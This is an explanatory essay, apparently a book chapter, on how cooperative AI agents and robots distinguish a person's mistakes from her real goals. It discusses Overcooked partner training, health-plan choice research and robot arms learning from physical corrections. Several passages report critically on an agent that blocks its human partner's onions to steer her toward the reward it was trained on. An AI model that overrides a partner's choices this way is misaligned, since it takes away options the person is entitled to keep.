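In all these cases, an agent or its designer can give the person the missing fact or option and see whether she changes her behaviour. They can show the shopper the cheap packet, tell the supervisor which switch is which, or mention the metro to the tourist. If she then chooses differently, she probably made the earlier choice because she lacked that fact or option. If she understands and still chooses as before, she probably has a reason that the agent's reward leaves out.

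The ten soups left open whether the partner was misinformed or liked onion soup. The agent can help settle this by announcing the tomato bonus. Suppose a misinformed partner who understands the announcement then picks tomatoes with probability 0.9, while a partner who likes onion soup still picks onions with probability 0.9. Three more onion soups would be 729 times as likely from the partner who likes onion soup as from the one who had been misinformed.

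Hong and colleagues' agent nearly ran this test when it moved tomatoes near its partner, which gave her an easier option without removing the old one. Blocking the onions was not a test of this kind, because it took an option away.

### Health plans that cost more in every outcome

The answer that such a test gives is usually hard to check, because a person who turns down the better-scoring option may value something else about the one she picked. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examines a setting where that explanation is much less plausible, using the health plans that 23,894 employees of a US firm chose from a large menu. The plans differed only in their premium and in how they divided medical bills between the employee and the insurer. An employee pays her own bills up to the deductible, after which the insurer starts to pay. The firm priced the plans so that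 nearly every one with a lower deductible was dominated, meaning that an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible left the employee financially better off whatever happened to her health.

Take two invented plans with deductibles of \$1,000 and \$500, where the insurer pays everything above the deductible. The plan with the lower deductible costs \$600 more a year in premiums. If an employee's medical bills come to $x$ dollars, choosing it costs her an extra

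$$600 - \big[\min(x, 1000) - \min(x, 500)\big]$$

The part in brackets is what the lower deductible saves her, which is at most \$500. So she loses \$600 in a healthy year and \$100 in a very bad one. Fear of illness doesn't justify the choice, because she loses money even when she is ill.

Most of the employees chose a dominated plan. Bhargava and colleagues put the excess spending at 24% of the premiums for the chosen plans. Low-income employees were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees did not switch to a more economical plan the following year.

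An observer who assumed that the employees understood their plans would have to explain this by something other than the yearly cost. A lack of savings is a reasonable candidate. In the invented example, the higher premium comes to \$50 a month, while a \$1,000 bill may arrive all at once. An employee with no savings might be able to afford the premium but not the bill. An observer comparing only yearly totals would not see this constraint. A lack of savings would also fit the pattern among low earners, though so would a poorer understanding of insurance.

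Bhargava and colleagues followed up with experiments in which people made hypothetical choices between plans. Dominated plans remained popular when the menu was short and simple, so the size of the firm's menu was not the main cause. People chose dominated plans less often when the researchers explained the financial consequences clearly. The researchers concluded that people chose these plans mainly because they understood health insurance poorly, and less because of an informed dislike of high deductibles.

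This is good evidence that most of these choices were errors by the employees' own standards, but weaker evidence about any particular employee. The experiments used hypothetical choices, where nobody has to find \$1,000 in a bad month, so they may have missed some people whose real difficulty was cash. An agent that moved everyone to the cheaper plan would probably have helped most of them and hurt a few. A clear explanation could save much of the same money while letting an employee on a tight budget keep the plan she can manage.

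### Where the test can mislead

Few apparent mistakes are as clear as choosing a dominated health plan. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines that choice alongside another apparent mistake, using records from 2014 to 2017 and a survey of employees at a large public university. Many people don't save enough for retirement to collect all the money their employer would add. This looks like turning down free money, but an employee has to put away some of her own to collect it. If she needs that money for rent, refusing may be the right choice for her. Explaining the scheme again would not change her mind, and an observer who didn't know about the rent might decide that she was slow to understand.

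The same uncertainty arises whenever someone is told the information and carries on as before, because she may not have taken it in. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the misinformed cook misses the announcement about the tomato bonus. Three more onion soups then favour the onion lover by only about 5 to 1, instead of 729 to 1. Even a hundred more would not raise that above 5 to 1, because a cook who missed the announcement keeps making onion soup just as the onion lover does. Asking her which soup scores more would help far more than watching her cook.

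A change in behaviour can also mislead, because people may respond to the message without having been wrong about the facts. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants a reward function, then trained some to compare stretches of behaviour by counting the points earned and others by judging how far the decisions fell short of the best available. The training changed which behaviour people said they preferred, although the reward function stayed the same.

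A partner in a kitchen may likewise hear an announcement about tomatoes as an instruction. Suppose an onion lover has a 10% chance of making tomato soup just to be agreeable, and a misinformed cook has a 20% chance of missing the message. A switch to tomatoes, however long it lasts, is then at most 8 times as likely from the misinformed cook as from the onion lover. An agent that announces the bonus while standing in front of the onions should expect more people to give in, and so should learn less from a switch.

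The agent also has to be right about the fact. People changed their feedback on Elfie's routes to match whichever account of the ground they had read. An agent with a wrong map could persuade a careful partner to give up a detour she needed, then count her new route as proof that she had been mistaken.

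## Hidden-utility self-play, which treats a partner's habits as goals

An agent can find out whether its partner is mistaken by announcing a fact. It could also skip that question and learn to work well with whatever she keeps doing. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained an agent this way in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), assumes that a player who departs from the best strategy has her own reward, which the agent can't see.

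Their motivating example is an Overcooked layout called Distant Tomato. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points, and a mixed soup earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that cooking onions still earns more. Yu and colleagues first tried an existing method, fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains a pool of simulated partners and then trains one agent to play with all of them. Every partner in the pool played for points and settled on onions, so the final agent never trained with a partner that cooked tomatoes. When a player put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. It carried on as if she were cooking onions too, whereas the agent that guarded the onions was trying to change its partner's plan.

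### Simulated partners with rewards of their own

HSP fills half of the pool with partners who want other things. Each of them plays for a hidden reward

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2)$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$, such as picking up a tomato, happens when the two players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in situation $s$. The weight $w_k$ is how much the partner likes the event, and it can be negative. Yu and colleagues draw a set of weights at random. They then train a partner who maximises this hidden reward together with an agent that maximises the task reward, aiming for a point where neither could do better by changing its play alone. They repeat this for 36 sets of weights.

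Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers keep only 18 of the 36 partners. They calculate how often each event happens per game, on average, with each partner, then repeatedly add the partner whose averages differ most from those of the partners already chosen. They divide each average by the highest average for that event so that common events don't dominate. If the average for tomatoes is 12 with one partner and 3 with another, and the highest average for any partner is 15, the two differ by 9/15, or 0.6, on that event.

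The other 18 members of the pool play for points. The researchers saved them at the start, middle and end of their training, so some are beginners.

A final agent then plays with random members of the pool and learns to maximise the task reward. Its network has a memory of the game, so it can respond to signs of what its partner is doing. The agent gets no credit for satisfying the partner's hidden reward. It helps a partner who insists on tomatoes because making tomato soup is the best way to score with that partner, and it has no reason to help with preferences that don't affect the score.

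### A partner who prefers tomatoes

For Distant Tomato, the researchers drew each weight from a short list of values. The last column is an invented draw from those lists.

| Event | Possible weights | Example partner |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 | −5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 | 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0 |
| Picking up a soup | −5, 0, 5 | 0 |
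| Adding an ingredient that leaves a valid soup possible | −10, 0, 10 | 0 |
| Adding an ingredient without lowering the most the pot can earn | −10, 0, 10 | 0 |
| Adding an ingredient that makes a pot worthless | 0, 10 | 0 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | 0 |
| The points for an order | 0, 1 | 1 |

The example partner earns 60 points for taking three tomatoes and putting them in a pot. The order adds the usual 20, so a tomato soup is worth 80 to her. She loses 45 for making an onion soup, which leaves her 25 worse off even with the 20 for the order. If the last weight were 0, she would still fill pots with tomatoes, but her only reason to serve the soup would be to empty the pot.

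The lists allow 34,992 combinations, some of which give the partner very odd goals. For example, a partner with a weight of 10 on making pots worthless is rewarded for ruining soup. This simulated partner drops an onion into a pot of tomatoes on purpose, whereas a person who did so would usually have made a mistake.

Yu and colleagues defend the approach by proving that any fixed policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This resembles the degenerate explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which puts a person's whole policy into her reward, so that even noise counts as a preference. Yu and colleagues' proof assumes that a partner follows the noisily rational formula, applied to each action's long-term value to her. Suppose a player reaches a tomato 90% of the time and misses it 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the proof gives her a reward under which reaching it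 is worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than missing. If she missed more often, this difference would be smaller, as if she minded missing less.

Treating habits as goals doesn't matter if the aim is only to produce varied practice partners. An agent can learn the same teamwork with a cook who keeps fetching tomatoes whether she likes tomatoes or has misread the rules. But it is a mistake to take good teamwork with these partners as evidence that the agent gives people what they want.

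### Tests with scripts and volunteers

Yu and colleagues tested the HSP agent with scripted partners it had not trained with. They compared it with FCP and two other methods, MEP and TrajDiv, whose simulated partners also play for points. In Distant Tomato, one script only put tomatoes in pots. With this script, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points, or about 14 soups, while the other agents averaged between 15.6 and 23.3 points. With a script that also delivered soups about half of the time, the gap was smaller: HSP averaged 234.6 and the next best agent 180.4. In Counter Circuit, with a script that kept leaving onions on counters, HSP averaged 107.5 and the next best agent 88.9. In a few other pairings, HSP only matched the best of the other agents.

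Extra training rewards may have contributed to the result with tomatoes. In Distant Tomato, the final agent earned a bonus for picking up a tomato when an unfinished pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one. It lost points for putting the first tomato in an empty pot. These rewards in effect encouraged it to follow its partner's lead. However, according to the appendix, all the methods used such bonuses, and the other agents still added onions. Those agents would rarely have had a chance to earn the tomato bonus, though, because their practice partners cooked onions.

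Sixty volunteers then took part, 12 in each of five layouts. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. They first played freely with the four agents and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score they could get. The researchers made each agent wait seven timesteps before every move, because people in earlier trials disliked playing with a much faster partner.

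In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent averaged 1.41 correct placements of a tomato in a pot that already held tomatoes, while the other agents made none. Participants commonly described it as the best partner in this layout, yet it had the lowest average score of the four agents, about 319 points against 322 to 336. Scores varied so much between games that this difference may be due to chance. In Counter Circuit, it averaged about 157 points, around one soup more than MEP, and in a layout with three kinds of soup it led by nearly three soups.

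Yu and colleagues consider people's feedback more important than the score, because a player with her own preferences may choose a lower-scoring strategy. The free-play rankings are good evidence here because nobody had told the participants what to aim for. Participants ranked HSP highest in every layout except Coordination Ring, a narrow loop where they ranked MEP higher. But each layout had only 12 participants, and we can't tell from a ranking what someone was trying to do.

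### How the method has fared since

A more recent paper, *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), builds on HSP and reports better results. It also generates partners from hidden rewards, and trains a matching agent to respond as well as possible to each one. It then trains a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the matching agent's next action from records of earlier games. The system starts with no record of a new partner and adapts as they play more games.

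Wang and colleagues report that the system consistently outperformed methods that train against a pool of partners, including HSP, in Overcooked and a football simulation. People who played with it also found it more adaptive and reliable. But the simulated partners in the tests came from the same collection of hidden-reward players as those in training, though the system had not trained with those particular partners. Its success with them is therefore little evidence of how it would handle goals that the event list leaves out.

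*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for agents of this kind, including HSP. The researchers counted how often one player's action set up a useful action by the other, as when one leaves an onion on a counter and the other cooks it. The agents often failed to respond to partners who tried to cooperate in this way. The team could still score well, because in many layouts two players can work separately and a person can make up for an unhelpful agent. The score therefore won't show whether a partner who leaves onions out for the agent to cook gets the help she wants.

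*OvercookedV2* (2025) questions whether Overcooked is a suitable test. It attributes most of agents' trouble with unfamiliar partners in the game to situations missing from their training, rather than to difficulty coordinating. Such gaps may explain part of HSP's lead in Distant Tomato. An agent that had practised with half-filled pots of tomatoes might have learned to finish them even if none of its partners preferred tomatoes.

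### When she would rather have been told

An agent that treats every habit as a goal will accommodate a partner who would have welcomed correction. This error is the opposite of the steering agent's, and it could easily happen in Distant Tomato, where tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps and onion soup in 20. A newcomer might overlook the extra walking tomatoes require and conclude that they score faster. She wants as many points as possible, but she would fetch tomatoes just like someone who prefers them, so the HSP agent would help her make more tomato soup.

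Yu and colleagues say the volunteers who cooked tomatoes preferred them. Some did so in games where the researchers had asked for the highest possible score, so a false belief about how to achieve it is at least as plausible. The researchers asked for comments on whether the agents were cooperative and comfortable to play with, but those comments would probably not show which explanation was right.

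Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair can make either 17 onion soups or 14 tomato soups in a game, and each soup earns 20 points. If a player wants a high score but wrongly thinks tomato soup is the better choice, an agent that goes along with her leaves her with 280 points, 60 fewer than onion soup would earn. Its help may also keep her from noticing her mistake. She would have an obvious reason to rethink her plan if the agent ruined her soups, but 280 points is a respectable score, so she may never try onions.

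The agent can't learn during training that correcting a partner would help. Each partner's policy is fixed before the final agent plays with her, and the proof about hidden rewards covers only people who don't adapt. The pool includes beginners who play for points, but they never improve in response to the agent's actions. So the agent can't discover that a partner would switch to onions for the rest of the game if she saw how much faster they were.

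The training also doesn't forbid steering a partner. The final agent maximises the task reward, so it could have learned to stand in a partner's way if that had raised the score. It learned to be accommodating from the partners it practised with, and no rule required it to respect their goals.

In a cooking game, over-accommodation is usually a milder error than blocking, because the misinformed player can still reach the onions whenever she changes her mind. Accommodation is more harmful when the person is trying to learn. For example, if a driving instructor brakes every time a learner forgets to, the car stays safe but the learner will keep forgetting.

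### Goals the event list leaves out

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable events requires knowing the game well. Their events cover handling ingredients, dishes and soups but not walking, so no weight can represent a player who wants to practise a route or stay out of a crowded corner. There is also no event for learning the game or doing a fair share of the work.

A hidden reward that adds up weighted events can't represent every goal. If the first tomato in a pot is worth 10 to a partner, so is the thirtieth, so the reward can't describe a partner who wants just one tomato soup for variety. It also can't describe one who wants to alternate between soups, because that depends on which soup she served last. The proof doesn't show that the method handles these goals. It allows any hidden reward, whereas the researchers drew theirs from a small family, and it covers only players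 whose choices depend only on the current state of the game.

A partner from the pool can also have the same habit as another player for a different reason. The lists of weights include none for putting ingredients on counters, the side goal that Hong and colleagues gave some of their players. But a partner who earns 5 for every onion she takes from the dispenser has to put each one down before taking the next, so she may cover the counters with onions anyway. An agent that clears away and cooks those onions helps her by making room for more, though it would annoy a player who was building up a stock. If the agent had practised only with her, it would have no reason to treat that player differently.

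### What people like in a partner

In Distant Tomato, the partner people liked most did not have the best score. Three 2025 studies examine what else people want from an AI partner, and they differ in how much they reveal about a person's goals.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed choices by 287 people in a game where a person and an AI agent catch moving targets for a shared score. Each player steers by selecting a target, and a marker shows which one. One of the five agents, called Ignorant, ignored the person's selection and often caught targets she was heading for. Another, called Omit, used the same planning method but left her the target she had selected and any she would catch on the way. Participants played with two agents and said which they preferred, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15.

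People chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings when there were few targets and 23% when there were many, compared with 65% and 62% for Omit. This consideration barely lowered the team's score. Omit's teams scored slightly less than Ignorant's when there were few targets and about the same when there were many.

Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect on the choice. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and minded falling behind more than getting ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets from them. A statistical model based on such records of play predicted 62% of choices correctly. A model based on questionnaire answers predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many, though people who had already made up their minds about an agent may have answered accordingly.

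These choices measure players' liking for a partner. A side goal, such as wanting to contribute, may explain them, but the researchers gave everyone the same aim and didn't ask about any other goals. They also paid a flat \$5, so nobody lost money by preferring a partner that scored less. Selecting a target reveals more about a player's goal, since it shows exactly what she wants next. But the selection can be a mistake. Players could select a target that was too far away to catch, and by the researchers' description Omit would still have left it for them.

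For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. Each person played four games with each of two of the study's eight AI agents. To give people a financial reason to care about the score, the researchers paid them \$5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score, up to a total of \$30.

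The final score was still a weak guide to how people rated an agent's teamwork. The correlation was 0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that moved at random, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings of the other agents. Among those other agents, ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with a measure of how varied an agent's actions were, and 0.23 with its average score when playing with others trained by the same method. The researchers calculated both measures from games between AI agents alone. These correlations are also weak, and because each measure has only one value per agent, one or two unusual agents could affect them greatly.

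The ratings covered trust, predictability and whether each side understood the other's intentions. They measured what people thought of a teammate, not what people wanted from the game. Participants could also press a button whenever an agent's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent could have known the card was unplayable. Some of the other presses may have followed moves whose purpose the person missed, since people can misjudge an agent's strategy much as an agent can misjudge theirs. Siu and colleagues warn that a move that helps only later can look like a blunder and damage trust.

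McDonald and Gonzalez's adjustable kitchen partner resembles one of HSP's simulated partners, except that a person sets its weights. In the experiment testing this control, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent and earned a bonus for each dish. They could choose the settings of one version, see but not change those of another, and neither see nor change those of the third.

With the score held constant, people rated their enjoyment 1.39 points higher on a 21-point scale when they chose the settings than when the settings were hidden. That is slightly more than the 1.23 points added by delivering one more dish. Choosing the settings also raised enjoyment by 0.83 points compared with seeing them but being unable to change them. Participants then picked a partner for one last round. McDonald and Gonzalez estimate that, after adjusting for scores, most people in every layout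 would choose the partner they could control.

The ratings again measure how much people liked the agent, but the settings they chose are closer to a statement of their goals. In three of the five layouts, people tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people valued a predictable partner above the best score. But each person had only three rounds to use the controls in a layout before making a final choice, so some may not have known that another setting would score higher.

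## A robot arm that notices when a correction fits no goal it knows

The simulated partners in hidden-utility self-play could only have goals drawn from a list of events their designers wrote. Any agent that relies on such a list may eventually meet someone whose goal isn't on it. Research on robot arms offers a way for an agent to notice this.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a robot arm that carries objects while a person stands nearby. She can push the arm if she doesn't like what it is doing, and the robot treats the push as evidence of what she wants. In their example, she pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. The robot's model has no term for distance from people, but it does have one for height above the table, and her push happens to lower the arm a little. So the robot concludes that she wants the arm closer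 to the table and lowers it for the rest of the trip.

### Working out what a push was for

The robot judges a path $\xi$ by its features, such as height above the table, which it adds up along the path to get a total $\Phi(\xi)$. Each feature has a weight in $\theta$. The weights are costs, so a higher weight on height makes the robot keep the arm lower. If $\xi_R$ is the path the robot had planned and $\xi_H$ is the path after the push, a standard learner changes its weights to

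$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a single push counts. A push that lowers the arm makes the difference in brackets negative and so raises the weight on height, whatever the push was for. It doesn't help to have the robot keep track of how uncertain it is about the weights. It would still be asking which weights are right, when none of them are.

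The remedy relies on people not wanting to push harder than necessary. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it more or less straight down. The robot therefore compares the effort of her push, $\|u_H\|^2$, with that of the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $\|u_H^*\|^2$. From this it estimates the $\beta$ of the noisily rational formula for that one push:

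$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can apply force. An efficient push has a high $\hat\beta$. A low $\hat\beta$ means that her push was a very inefficient way to change a feature the robot knows about, so she was probably trying to change something else.

Bobu and colleagues turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability by comparing it with values from earlier pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot then shrinks its update:

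$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1 + \Gamma_0}\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

$\Gamma_1$ is the probability, given $\hat\beta$, that she meant to change a known feature, multiplied by how likely the observed change in the features would then be. $\Gamma_0$ is the same product for the case where she meant something else. The fraction is 1 when the robot is sure that she meant to change a known feature, so it learns as usual, and 0 when it is sure that she didn't, so it learns nothing.

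The numbers in this example are invented. The robot's only feature is height, with a weight of 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. People can push down or sideways, so $k$ is 2. Each of three people lowers the cup by one unit, for which a downward push of 1 would have been enough. Suppose earlier pushes make the robot 90% sure that a person is correcting the height when $\hat\beta$ is 4, and 10% sure when it is 0.11. Suppose also that the change in height is equally likely whether or not the person is correcting it, so the fraction in the formula equals the robot's probability that they are.

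| What she wants | Her push | $\hat\beta$ | New weight on height, standard learner | New weight on height, shrunken update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup lower | 1 down, 0.5 sideways | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The arm further from her | 1 down, 3 sideways | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The cup lower, but she pushes clumsily | 1 down, 3 sideways | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The shrunken update suits the second person, who never asked for a lower cup, but the third person did ask for one and will have to push again. The robot can't treat them differently because their pushes are identical. It can use a low $\hat\beta$ to detect that it doesn't understand a push, but not to work out why.

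A correction may fit no goal the robot knows for reasons other than a missing goal or clumsiness. The person might wrongly believe that pushing the arm sideways lowers it. Or a stiff shoulder might prevent her from pushing down, even though that would be the gentlest way to correct the arm.

### Tests with a real arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. They told each person what to change, such as the cup's angle or height, or the arm's distance from the person, so that the purpose of each push was known. The arm did not learn during this test. Afterwards, the researchers changed which features the program knew about, so they could analyse the same push with and without the feature the person had meant to correct.

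The estimated $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the program included that feature. When it didn't, $\hat\beta$ was usually close to zero, but the pushes still changed the included features enough to mislead a standard learner.

The researchers then ran a study with 12 participants and an arm that learned from their pushes. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and left it out in the other. Every participant tried both the standard learner and the new method.

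When the model lacked the feature, the new method brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one. When the model had the feature, the method's extra caution made no significant difference to how close the path was. Participants also reported less trouble with the robot changing things they had been happy with.

But participants did not rate the new method significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. A robot with no term for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, no matter how carefully it treats each push. The method only stops the robot from learning something false from those pushes.

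The researchers showed participants the path they were supposed to teach. This gave the study a clear standard for measuring errors, but meant that no participant corrected the robot for their own reasons.

### A good fit can be wrong too

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to people who guide the arm through a whole task. Twelve people guided the arm to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The program's hypotheses combined 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop) with nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

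When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the program recognised this with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the program had no feature for, every weighting got a low $\beta$.

But the result changed when the arm started from a different position. Some people who moved the arm away from their bodies now also moved it away from the laptop, and the program concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A robot that learned from those routes might protect the laptop but bring hot coffee too close to a person when the route that avoided the laptop passed near them. This mistake is harder to catch than the clumsy push because the program's high confidence gives no sign of an error.

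Keeping the cup close to the table caused the opposite problem. The program rated a route highest if it dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration could therefore look too poor for the program to identify the goal, even though the program accounted for height. It identified the goal only when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

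Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a low $\beta$ could mean that either the reward or the planner is wrong. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a longer list of goals makes it more likely that one will fit by accident. They propose collecting more varied demonstrations, since a wrong goal is less likely to explain them all. That would help with the laptop, but it may not help with the cup, which people may lower gradually wherever it starts.

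### An agent that hands back control

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no known goal has a $\beta$ above some threshold, a robot working with a person could stop and ask her what she wants. A robot doing a task near a person could instead dismiss the push and carry on. Dismissing it avoids learning the wrong thing, but the woman who wanted the arm further away could not move it there lastingly by pushing.

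Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, give the person control instead. Their user steers a simulated arm from a keyboard, and the robot guesses where she is going and blends its own commands with hers. It estimates a $\hat\beta$ for every goal it knows, by comparing her movements so far with the best route to that goal. If $\hat\beta$ is the value for the most likely goal, her share of the control is

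$$\min(1,\, 1/\hat\beta)$$

So she has a quarter of the control when $\hat\beta$ is 4, and all of it when $\hat\beta$ is 1 or less.

Many assistants decide how much to help by comparing the goals they know. In an invented example, a user's movements have a probability of one in ten thousand under one known goal and one in a million under the only other. The assistant would be 99% sure of the first goal, although neither explains what she is doing. Zurek and colleagues observed this problem when they tested an arm following a route to a goal missing from the robot's list. A rule based on relative probability soon took all control away from the user, while the researchers' own rule left her in full control.

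In another test, an expert user tried to pour out a cup at a place the robot didn't know about. An earlier assistance method pulled the arm toward a known goal near her route, and she had to fight it. With the new method, she finished the task herself. The robot then asked for demonstrations, learned the skill from them and could help with it the next time. Zurek and colleagues report that a user study also favoured their method for unknown tasks, and that it still performed well on known ones.

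A steering agent in the kitchen could use the same signal to stop steering. Suppose its list contains only one goal, scoring points under the tomato rule, and its partner keeps making onion soup. Her fitted $\beta$ is zero, so the agent stops steering. That suits her if she likes onion soup, but if she hasn't heard about the bonus, she loses help she would have wanted.

The difficulty is greater for a steering agent than for the arm, because the steering agent's designers built it to help people who play badly as measured by the task reward, and those people are the most likely to have a low $\beta$. A strict threshold would protect people with side goals, but it would also prevent much of the help the agent was built to give.

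Adding "wants onion soup" to the list of goals would not solve this, since that goal would fit a misinformed partner just as well. The designer would also have to set a separate threshold for each task, because $\beta$ has no universal scale. A value of 0.11 indicated a poor fit in the push example, but the same value describes someone who reliably picks her favourite soup when it is worth 20 points more than another.

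### Teaching the robot a missing feature

If the person does have a goal that the robot lacks, she can teach it to the robot. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) begins where the 2018 method ends, with a correction the robot can't explain. The robot asks her for "feature traces", sequences of positions along which the missing feature steadily decreases. The woman who wanted more room could start with the arm right next to her, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until she no longer minded.

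She doesn't have to name the feature or write a formula for it. By default, the robot assumes the feature's value is about 1 at the start of the trace and about 0 at the end. Each position has a lower value than every earlier one, so a trace of ten positions gives the robot 45 comparisons. A demonstration of the whole task would mix her wish for distance with everything else she wanted from the trip, such as keeping the cup upright.

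Once the robot has learned the feature, it can give that feature a weight and plan new paths. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also applies the method before any correction, with the person teaching the features one at a time and then showing the robot how to combine them.

The method assumes that people who correct the robot know what they were trying to correct. This is reasonable for the woman who wanted more room. The clumsy pusher also knows what she wanted, but the robot already has a feature for height, so she has no missing feature to teach. If she shows it a trace anyway, the robot will learn height a second time. That wastes her time, but it does reveal what her push was for. If someone has a false belief about how the arm works, a trace might not reveal it, because a trace only shows what she wants.

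### Locating what the teaching left unclear

A robot may also have the right feature on its list and still learn the wrong weight for it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not mind how close it gets, or she may mind but have been unable to attend to everything at once.

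They write the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature $\phi_i$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, which is zero both if she doesn't care about the laptop ($\theta_i = 0$) and if she cares but gave it no attention ($\beta_i = 0$). So even under this specific model of human error, we can't tell from her demonstrations which explanation is right.

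A person's demonstrations can show which feature the robot should be uncertain about. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind. If she now keeps the arm well away from the laptop, for example, she probably cared about that distance all along.

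Twelve people tried this with a real arm. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available paths. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation, and by 0.016 when it only showed them what it had learned so far. These changes are small, and the gain depended on giving the new demonstrations more weight for the feature the robot had named.

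Demonstrating again is hard for someone who struggled the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show the person two paths and ask which she prefers. Before choosing the paths, the robot keeps its estimates for features she taught well and discards those for features she taught poorly. Otherwise it might start out confident that the laptop doesn't matter, and her first few answers would only undo that mistake. The robot assumes a weight near zero for features that seem irrelevant to the task.

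The robot then picks the two paths whose comparison it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, so the two paths tend to differ in those. The robot can also name these features and ask her to focus on them when she compares the paths. Tulli and colleagues' agent also asks targeted questions, but about goals the person left unstated rather than ones she demonstrated poorly.

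In simulations of two tasks, the revised starting point improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard way of choosing questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks under every combination of the two ideas. The revised starting point and the explanations each improved the reward significantly, by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

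Participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, though. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them herself. The simulations suggest a similar problem with weighing features. When only one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't indicate how much that feature mattered relative to the others.

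The study also made the diagnosis easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the robot which features were unclear and told every participant what to care about, and a simulated person had given the initial demonstrations. In ordinary use, the robot may wrongly classify a feature as one the woman taught badly. It would then discard a good estimate and perform worse until her answers supplied a new one. Both papers assume the robot has a list of candidate features, so neither method would detect that she wants more room if distance from people isn't on the list.

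A feature on the list may still have little chance of being treated as relevant. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to decide which features are irrelevant, based on what "a typical human" would consider necessary for the task. The prompt tells it to mark unclear cases as irrelevant. In one demonstration, an arm carries a knife through a kitchen containing a stove, a cat and a red mug, and the researchers treat the mug as a distraction.

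Suppose the mug is an heirloom and its owner wants the knife kept well away from it. The robot would start by assuming that this side goal has almost no weight. Her answers could still correct this if the robot asked her to compare the paths as a whole. But if the robot asks her to concentrate on the cat, it assumes that the mug has no influence on her answer, so it won't learn about the mug even if she chooses a path because of it.

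## When to steer, ask or leave the partner alone
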